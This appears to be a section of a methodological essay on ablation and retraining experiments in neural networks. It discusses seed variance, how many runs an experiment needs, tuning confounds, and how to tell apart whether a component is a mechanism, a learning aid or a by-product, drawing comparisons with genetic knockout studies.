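### When the average describes no model

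In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that outcomes often fall into clusters when a model is barely able to learn a skill. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each copy to random values. They then trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions.

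When questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. The share of questions therefore affected how many copies learned the format. The ordinary training losses of the 80 copies formed a distribution with one smooth peak, so looking only at the loss would not have revealed any clusters.

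When only some runs learn a skill, their average accuracy reflects both how many learned it and how well it works in those that did. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges in which wider models had lower average accuracy. Accuracy did not fall with width among the runs that had learned the task, so the average fell because a smaller share of runs learned it.

An ablation can change how often models learn a mechanism without changing how well the mechanism works. Suppose that 80% of ordinary runs learn mechanism A, which scores 90% on some test, and the rest learn mechanism B, which scores 30%. The average is 78%. Removing an ingredient lowers the share of runs with A to 50%, and the average drops to 60%. A works as well as before in every model that has it, although the lower average could suggest that the removal damaged it. The average would also be 60% if the shares had stayed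 the same and A's own score had dropped from 90% to 67.5%. The scores of individual runs distinguish these two cases.

An experiment with five runs per condition can easily miss the change. On average, four ordinary runs and two or three ablated runs would have A, but there is a 24% chance that at least as many ablated runs as ordinary runs would have it. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions in small samples, would find a significant difference only about 7% of the time.

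### Stable algorithms in changing heads

To count the runs that use mechanism A, we must decide what counts as the same mechanism. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the Pythia language models over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. A name mover is the type of head that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" when both names appeared earlier in the text. Another head, which continues sequences such as days of the week, lost that role late in training just as a different head took it over. Performance on the tasks remained stable.

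To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues divided the name task into three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Others use this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. The name movers copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

At successive checkpoints, more than 50% of the relevant effect generally passed through the heads responsible for each step, and more than 70% through the heads in the last step. These shares did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles. Models with up to 2.8 billion weights used much the same algorithm, although the 160-million-weight model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used in the first step.

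Tigges and colleagues tested stability over training time and model size, but not across seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) compared nine seeds of a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. The layers containing the most important attention heads for identifying the intended sense of an ambiguous word varied from seed to seed. The timing of development can be more consistent. In the same nine models, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that attention to the previous token began to change after about 1,000 training steps in every seed.

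If a head no longer performs its usual function after an ablation, another part of the network may have learned that function because the seed changed. Researchers need to search the whole network before they conclude that the function is gone. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds means choosing to treat the differences between them as noise. That is reasonable for a head's position, but it would have hidden the main finding of the parentheses experiment.

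### How many runs are enough?

For a measure without clusters, the required number of runs follows from a standard formula. Let $\delta$ be the true gap between two conditions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between seeds, assumed equal in both. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, one needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

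runs per condition. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.

The perplexity gap that Haviv and colleagues found on WikiText-103 between learned encodings and none was 0.55. The five standard runs of Press and colleagues have a standard deviation of 0.34, so

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.34^2}{0.55^2} \approx 6.$$

The experimenters would have to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs, which raises the number to about seven.

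The standard deviation of 0.34 comes from models that Press and colleagues trained with the same design and dataset as Haviv and colleagues, but which read 3,072 tokens at a time instead of 512. It is also a rough estimate because it is based on only five runs. If perplexities are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.97, which corresponds to between 3 and 50 runs per condition. The spread can also differ between conditions. The best new block order that Press and colleagues found had a standard deviation of only 0.10 over five seeds.

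The observed gap of 0.55 is noisy, so the number of runs the formula gives is uncertain. If the true gap is half as large, the number of runs needed quadruples to about 24.

For a change in the share of runs with some mechanism, from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the corresponding formula is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% requires about 36 runs per condition, and somewhat more with an exact test. Few ablation studies have nearly that many runs, although Zhao and colleagues had more by using small models and partial resets.

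### Differences that more seeds cannot remove

Training with more seeds reduces noise, but it does not correct a bias that favours the same condition in every run. Mouse studies have the same problem when mutants and their littermates differ in genetic background.

Experimenters often choose the learning rate (the size of each training step) for the ordinary model only. On WikiText-103, Haviv and colleagues trained all their models with settings that other researchers had developed for a model with sinusoidal encodings. A learning rate chosen for the model without encodings might narrow the 0.55 gap, but repeating the experiment with the old settings could not reveal this.

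Tuning can change the outcome of a comparison between optimisers. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) reproduces an earlier result in which two popular optimisers did worse than two others when only the initial learning rate was tuned. When the optimisers' other settings were tuned too, all four reached almost the same error. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, likewise conclude that copying settings from one optimiser to another makes a comparison unfair.

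Tuning each condition separately helps rule out an unlucky choice of learning rate as the cause of a difference between them. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) compares weight decay during only the first 10% of training with constant weight decay and with none. Early decay lowered the final loss by 0.007 to 0.015 nats relative to the best tested settings for each alternative. The search covered a limited set of values, so better settings for the alternatives may exist, but an unlucky learning rate is now a much less likely explanation.

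Removing a component usually removes weights too. Sometimes this hardly matters. Learned encodings for 1,024 positions account for about 2 million of the 1.3 billion weights in Haviv's largest model, or 0.16%. In other cases, matching the number of weights makes the models differ in another way. A feed-forward block in Press's models has twice as many weights as an attention block, so varying the mix at a fixed total size meant that depth could range from 24 to 48 blocks.

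Monea, Ramji and colleagues (2026) also had to separate depth from size in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers*. Their models run the same layers up to five times, which adds depth without adding weights. At 150 million weights, the perplexity was 14.91, compared with 16.83 for a standard transformer. As a control, they trained a deeper, narrower ordinary model with about the same number of weights and the same effective depth as the looped model. Its perplexity was 17.69, so depth alone does not explain the gain. However, the control used far less computation per token, which could account for part of the gap.

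Models that read the same text can still receive different amounts of training. Şahin and colleagues' method left fewer tokens in the loss, so they also trained a model with random positions masked.

Experimenters must also decide when during training to compare models. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse as the learning rate falls, and they recommend waiting until each run has finished its schedule. Comparing models at equal loss, as Chen and colleagues did for BERT, helps distinguish a specific weakness from generally slower learning. But the models have then had different amounts of training, which may affect some skills.

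A skill that is missing when training stops may appear with more training. In the parentheses experiment, every model had mastered the familiar strings after at most 900,000 examples. When training ended at 1 million, only 53% had settled on either the counting or the nesting rule, and those that settled on nesting often did so long after their ordinary accuracy had levelled off. If Li and colleagues had stopped each run when accuracy levelled off, they would have classed some of these models as unable to nest. Singh's single-head networks would also have looked like failures if the experimenters had trained them only as long as the full network needed to succeed.

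### Large models trained only once

Seven runs per condition are practical for a small network but rarely for a large one. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion weights rarely repeat seeds. It uses three seeds for most models of up to 3.1 billion weights. These repeats showed that one variant raised the loss with some seeds and lowered it with others at two of the three training lengths, while another variant was worse than the baseline with every seed at all three lengths.

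*SPICE* (2026) instead uses one seed per configuration and uses the saved computing time for tuning. This is defensible because tuning removes a bias that extra seeds would not. However, small differences between the final losses cannot be interpreted without a separate estimate of the noise.

Monea and colleagues trained each model with four seeds at 150 million weights, but with only one seed at 450 million and 1 billion. At 150 million, the benefit of their method was much larger than the variation between seeds, and the larger models also benefited. The single-seed results are good evidence as long as variation between seeds does not grow much with model size, which is a safer assumption for perplexity than for particular skills.

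How much results vary between seeds depends heavily on the measure. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studied language models that first train on artificial bracket sequences. In three pairs of runs with 3 billion weights, the average gain across ordinary language tasks was between 1.7 and 1.9 points. The effect on BLiMP, a grammar test, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single pair could have suggested either harm or benefit. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights differed greatly on several benchmarks but much less in perplexity.

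Single runs at several model sizes can partly replace repeated seeds. Haviv's models without positional encodings did worse than their counterparts with learned encodings in all eight pairs. If encodings made no difference and each pair were an independent coin toss, all eight would come out the same way only once in 128 times. This is evidence for the direction of the effect but little evidence for its size, since the gap on the Pile moved irregularly from 0.11 to 0.03, 0.08 and 0.05 as the models grew.

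Experiments on small models can show that some networks can learn a skill without a given ingredient. The general form of an algorithm may also carry over to larger models, as it did for the name task, though Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

How often a mechanism appears across seeds is much less likely to carry over to models of other sizes. With 10% multiple-choice questions in the training mixture, the copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B split into two groups, whereas all copies of a model three times as large scored around chance or better. Increasing model size can also create clusters. When Zhao and colleagues trained three-layer models to form questions, most scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the correct grammatical rule from a simpler one. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%.

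## What the cases share, and which further experiments separate the explanations

More seeds make the result of a retraining experiment more reliable, but they don't show which explanation of it is right. The main cases allow quite different conclusions:

| Removed or suppressed | When | Behaviour afterwards | Did researchers look inside the altered system? | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
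| *egfl7* in zebrafish | From conception | Mostly normal blood vessels | Yes (proteins and messenger RNA) | Mutants no longer depend on the gene, while normal embryos do |
| *MyoD* and *Myf5* in mice | From conception | Muscle without either one, none without both | Incompletely (the 1993 work missed *Mrf4*) | At least one of three genes has to start muscle formation |
| Positional encodings | Before or late in training | Slightly worse prediction after early removal, almost no change after late removal and retraining | Yes (probes and attention patterns) | Causal transformers can learn word order without encodings, which make learning faster |
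| Seven of eight second-layer heads | Before training | Near-perfect accuracy, reached later | Partly | One head is enough to learn the task |
| The incentive to copy | Throughout training | Much worse copying, but many tasks survived | Yes (some induction heads remained) | Models can learn many tasks from examples with much less copying |
| Attention between grammatically related words | Throughout or early in training | Lower grammar scores under lasting suppression | Partly | BERT's grammar depends on something the penalty suppresses |
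| Massive activations | From the start | Prediction no worse, attention sinks still common | Yes (both structures) | Sinks can form without massive activations |
| Sentences like "a beautiful five days" | From the training data | Lower scores, but well above chance | No | Models learn much of the construction from other sentences |
| Weight decay in small parenthesis models | From the start | Same accuracy on familiar strings, often a different rule on new ones | Yes (attention patterns) | Equal scores can hide different rules |

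The behavior of an altered system shows fairly directly what the system can do without some part, but establishing what the ordinary system uses took a further experiment, such as injecting the morpholino into zebrafish that already lacked the gene.

### Four hypotheses about a component

Suppose researchers find a component that is active whenever a model performs some task. There are four main hypotheses about its role:

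- It is an irreplaceable mechanism. The finished model uses it, and training cannot find another way to do the task.
- It is a replaceable mechanism. The finished model uses it, but training can find another way.
- It is a learning aid. Training needs it on the way to a good solution, but the finished model does not.
- It is a by-product. Neither training nor the finished model needs it.

"Irreplaceable" here is relative to an architecture, a dataset and a training budget. In the ideal case, the hypotheses predict the following:

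| Hypothesis | Removal from the finished model | Removal from the start | Late removal, then brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreplaceable mechanism | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails | Behaviour stays lost |
| Replaceable mechanism | Behaviour fails | Behaviour survives | Behaviour returns |
| Learning aid | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails | Behaviour survives |
| By-product | Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives |

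Retraining from the start without the component cannot separate all four hypotheses. If the behaviour still develops, the component could be a replaceable mechanism or a by-product. If it doesn't, the component could be an irreplaceable mechanism or a learning aid. Removing the component from the finished model resolves both ambiguities, because the behaviour then fails only if the component is a mechanism.

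The other two experiments already give each hypothesis in this table its own pattern, so late removal seems unnecessary here. It becomes useful when a component is vestigial but entangled with the rest of the network. Chen and colleagues raised this possibility about BERT's grammatical heads. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Naomi Saphra, who took part in that study, compares such leftovers to the human tailbone. A leftover head might always add 2 to the correct answer's score while a later part of the network always subtracts 2. The two cancel out, but removing the head leaves the subtraction in place and harms the model.

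A learning aid of this kind would look like an irreplaceable mechanism, because the behaviour would fail whether experimenters removed the aid after training or left it out from the start. Brief retraining after the removal can distinguish the two explanations. If the component was a learning aid, the behaviour should return quickly, because the network only has to unlearn the subtraction.

An entangled by-product is harder to identify because it produces the same pattern of results as a replaceable mechanism. The behaviour fails when experimenters remove either one from the finished model, survives when the model is trained without it, and returns after brief retraining.

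To separate these explanations, researchers can change the information a component carries instead of removing it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this in *Copying Before Suppression* with attention heads that copy names. In sentences that mention one name twice, they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention. The heads then supported the substituted name. A head that always adds the same amount would not have responded to the substitution, so these heads were carrying the name's identity.

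### Three components that partly fit

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried late removal followed by retraining. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, to find names in text, then zeroed the half of its neurons most associated with place names. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it had recovered to 0.915, and neurons in earlier layers had come to represent place names.

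This fits a replaceable mechanism, but the retraining was not brief compared with the original fine-tuning, which took only three passes, so the remaining neurons may have learned the task again. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of DistilBERT without those neurons for two passes would show how much the ablated model had kept. In a second model, DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the selected ones, so it is doubtful that the selection found the neurons that mattered most there.

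Class-selective neurons come closer to being a learning aid. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* strongly penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers of an image classifier, with five seeds per condition. Applying the penalty from the start reduced accuracy throughout training, but accuracy was almost normal when the penalty began after the first pass through the data or later. In the finished network, removing selective neurons from these layers did less harm than removing random ones.

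The harm from the early penalty may still be unrelated to selectivity, because any strong extra term in the loss may harm a network that has just begun training. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property during the first pass would test this.

Positional encodings seem to fit both hypotheses. The finished model relies on them to some extent, but brief retraining can make up for their removal, and a model trained with them at first does better than one that never had them. Gelberg and colleagues tested how well models retrieved several hidden facts at once from passages twice as long as those in training. A model whose encodings were removed late in training succeeded 28.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% for a model that never had them. On two related tasks, the gaps were only 5.4 and 1.9 points.

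### When the predictions blur

A mechanism can look like a by-product if self-repair or an active backup makes up for its removal. Removing the mechanism together with whatever compensates for it can reveal either one. Hu and colleagues describe a similar test in mice, where an area on each side of the brain helps plan movements. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern recovered quickly afterwards, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the planning period ended. This suggests that each side helps restore the other.

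Slower learning causes the opposite error. If a model without the component learns more slowly and training stops too soon, experimenters can mistake a replaceable mechanism for an irreplaceable one, or a by-product for something that helps learning. To guard against this, they can train for longer or check whether the behaviour is still improving when training ends. Experiments that remove a component late need a similar control, which is to train a new network for the same brief period the damaged network is given to recover. Unless the new network does much worse, the damaged network's recovery is weak evidence about what it had retained.

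The removal may also fail to isolate the intended component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of switching off single heads in GPT-2 Small. One zeroes part of the attention block's output after the block has mixed its heads together, so it does not isolate any head. The other zeroes each head before the mixing. The two methods' effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. An error like this in the finished-model test would make the comparison meaningless.

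### Methods that fill the remaining gaps

Inspecting the retrained model is the most direct way to find out how it performs the task. The old mechanism may have formed in a different place, a backup may have grown stronger, or training may have produced a new mechanism. Once researchers have found a component that may be responsible, they should remove it from both the retrained model and the ordinary one. If removing it harms only the retrained model, they can remove it from the ordinary model together with the original component to test whether it was already a backup there.

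Tracking checkpoints shows the order in which mechanisms develop. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. A function-vector head outputs a summary of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, and adding this summary to another run can make the model perform the task without examples. In models with more than 1 billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random heads.

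Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none later became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. Checkpoints cannot establish this, because a head might go through an induction stage without benefiting from it. The Hapax experiment tests the idea more directly. It provides evidence against induction being strictly necessary, but does not rule out a smaller benefit.

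Checkpoints can also show whether a difference between models is lasting or only a delay. Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) describes text classifiers that formed clusters that behaved differently on new data. The worse cluster might have consisted of slower models that would eventually join the better one. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it during training, though some other models moved to the better cluster.

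Moving weights between checkpoints tests whether a component that develops later is enough to improve an earlier model. Dahiya and Blondin used the name task studied in GPT-2 Small, in which "John" occurs twice and the answer is "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models go through a period of preferring "John". The 160-million-weight model's accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing between the names, even though its predictions of ordinary text kept improving.

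At that point, several heads were already copying the repeated name. A head that later lowers the score of "John" was almost inactive, with less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". A thousand steps later, the figure was 85%. Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's final weights into the same head at the early checkpoint and left everything else alone. The table gives the average lead of the correct name's score over the repeated name's:

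| Weights in the model | Early checkpoint | With the transplanted head | Finished model | Share of the gap closed | Share closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% | −5% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% | 11% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% | 6% |

One head was therefore enough to reverse the early preference, although the final behaviour also depends on other components. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the eight heads that most strongly promote the correct name closed 88% of the gap.

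A successful transplant is good evidence about what the early model lacked, but a failed one would be ambiguous. The transplanted head might depend on other components that have not developed yet. Weights from a run with another seed might fail because the two networks store information in different directions, as Singh and colleagues found when they copied a first layer from one network to another. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the transplant does not explain why copying develops before suppression. To find out, researchers would have to change the data or intervene during training.

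Restoring a removed part tests whether the damage is permanent. When researchers lifted the penalty on class selectivity after the first few passes, the network recovered slowly, over more than 20 further passes. The early burst of selectivity is therefore not strictly required, although the researchers describe this stage as a critical period. As in the BERT study, lifting the penalty also restores everything else it suppressed.

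Varying the strength of an intervention can reveal a threshold. Suppressing selectivity from the start made little difference at a penalty strength of 1, did some harm at 5, and did much more at 10 and 20. Leavitt and Morcos had also found serious harm beyond strengths of about 1 to 5, depending on the network and images. The two studies may therefore seem to conflict partly because they used different penalty strengths.

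Varying the strength of an intervention can also distinguish a weak mechanism from an absent one. Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early head's output by 16 in the smallest of the three models, and accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 36.3%. The head was not performing a weak version of its later function, so training must have changed what it computes.

### The whole sequence on an invented component

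Suppose a small language model writes "colour" in British texts and "color" in American ones, choosing correctly 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One attention head attends to earlier words with a distinctively British or American spelling, such as "centre". Researchers train ten models from different seeds and identify this head in each by what it attends to, because its position varies between seeds.

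Leaving out a single head from the start would be a poor test, because another head would probably learn the same job. The researchers instead block attention to telltale spellings in every head throughout training. The invented results below are in a sensible order, with the cheaper experiments first:

| Experiment | Accuracy | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the head's output with its average in the finished models | 64% (96% for a random head in the same layer) | The models depend on the head or have adapted to it |
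| Insert its output from a text with the other spelling | 23% | The head carries the spelling, so it is not an entangled leftover |
| Halve its output, then quarter it | 95%, then 82% | A small reduction would have missed the head's role |
| Track it through the checkpoints | Rises just after the head forms in all ten models | The timing fits |
| Move its final weights to a checkpoint from before the rise | From 52% to 81% (52% with a random head) | The early models mainly lacked this head |
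| Keep the head off and retrain for 2% of the original steps | 92% (50% for a new network) | The trained models can replace it quickly |
| Train from the start with telltale spellings blocked | 70% at the usual length, 91% at twice the length | Models can learn without it, but more slowly |
| Inspect the blocked models and remove the heads they now use | 50% | They rely on words such as "lorry" and "London" |
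| Remove the same kind of heads from the ordinary models | 96%, or 50% with the spelling head off too | Ordinary models have a weak backup |
| Lift the block and continue training | From 91% to 96% | Access to the spellings explains the remaining gap |

The spelling head is a replaceable mechanism that also makes learning faster. The blocked models reached 70% when retrained for the usual time and 91% when trained for twice as long. A researcher who saw only the first result might have called the head irreplaceable, and one who saw only the second might have called it a by-product.

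The second experiment is especially useful. If inserting the other spelling had left accuracy at 96%, the head would not have been supplying the information about which spelling to use, and the drop to 64% would have needed a different explanation.

### Where the comparison with genetics breaks down

If removing a part raises the loss, gradient descent adjusts the remaining weights to lower it again, and can give the other parts new functions. A developing embryo has no such signal. It follows a programme shaped by past evolution and can compensate only in ways that programme already allows, whether or not they make up for what was removed. In one of the *clh-1* worms, for example, the activity of related genes fell instead of rising.

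A healthy knockout is better evidence that normal animals can already compensate for the missing gene than a successful retrained model is that the ordinary model has a backup, because training may have built the substitute from scratch. The difference is smaller over several generations, since breeding can select helpful variants, as it may have done in the *slc25a46* fish.

A gene such as *MyoD* is also the same gene in every mouse, while the third head of a layer may do different jobs in two networks that differ only in seed. Many training ablations leave out data or change the loss rather than remove a part. This alters what training rewards, which is more like raising an animal in a different environment than deleting a gene.

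Models also have practical advantages. Researchers can copy a finished model exactly, damage one copy and keep the other as a control. They can rerun training with the same seed and record every activation. Geneticists usually have to compare littermates and choose in advance which tissues, ages and molecules to measure. Overlooking a change like the one in *Mrf4* is therefore more understandable in a mouse than in a network, where researchers can inspect every number, although they still have to know what to look for.

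### Is a mechanism's history part of its explanation?

In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says most interpretability researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, argue that a science of AI has to explain why training produces a behaviour. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training finishes, redirect a run that is going wrong, and design training that reliably produces what they want.

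One argument for this view is that an account of training can apply to every model a procedure produces, while a description of one set of weights may not hold for a model trained with a different seed. Another is that the damage caused by removing a component can mislead researchers about what the component does. Saphra points out that switching off a neuron may make a model worse at French because the neuron interacts strongly with other parts, not because it has the role researchers had imagined.

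Neel Nanda, who worked on the studies of induction heads and self-repair, took the opposite view in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). Asked whether the field studies the final network or how training produced it, he answered that to a first order "it's entirely about looking at the final network". He especially wanted to be able to examine a particular system and work out whether it is deceptive. He also argued that the final network can be the best place to start even for someone interested in training. In his work on grokking, where a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, understanding the final network had made the earlier stages easy to interpret.

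Some definitions of mechanism support Nanda's side. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes a narrow definition, under which a mechanistic explanation is a complete causal pathway from a model's inputs to its outputs. Such a pathway can be complete without any account of training.

Nanda conceded that researchers might need the training history to explain leftovers, although he knew of no concrete example at the time. On the other side, Saphra concedes in The Gradient that some simple claims about a finished model need no history, and that causal claims require interventions as well as checkpoints. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats the two kinds of work as complementary, and notes that interpretability researchers have mostly described what networks learn and left open how the mechanisms form.

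Part of the dispute is over whether it matters more to know if a given model uses a component or if the next model will have it. Experiments on the given model can in principle settle the first question, because the answer depends only on that model's weights and inputs. The answer to the second depends on training. The harder disagreement is about whether experiments on finished models are reliable enough in practice, given problems such as leftovers from earlier in training that are entangled with components the model still uses.

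Saphra uses class-selective neurons as an example of how the usual approach can go wrong, but the example supports both sides. Removing these neurons from finished networks was enough to show that the networks could largely do without them, but researchers needed the training history to find out why the neurons were there.
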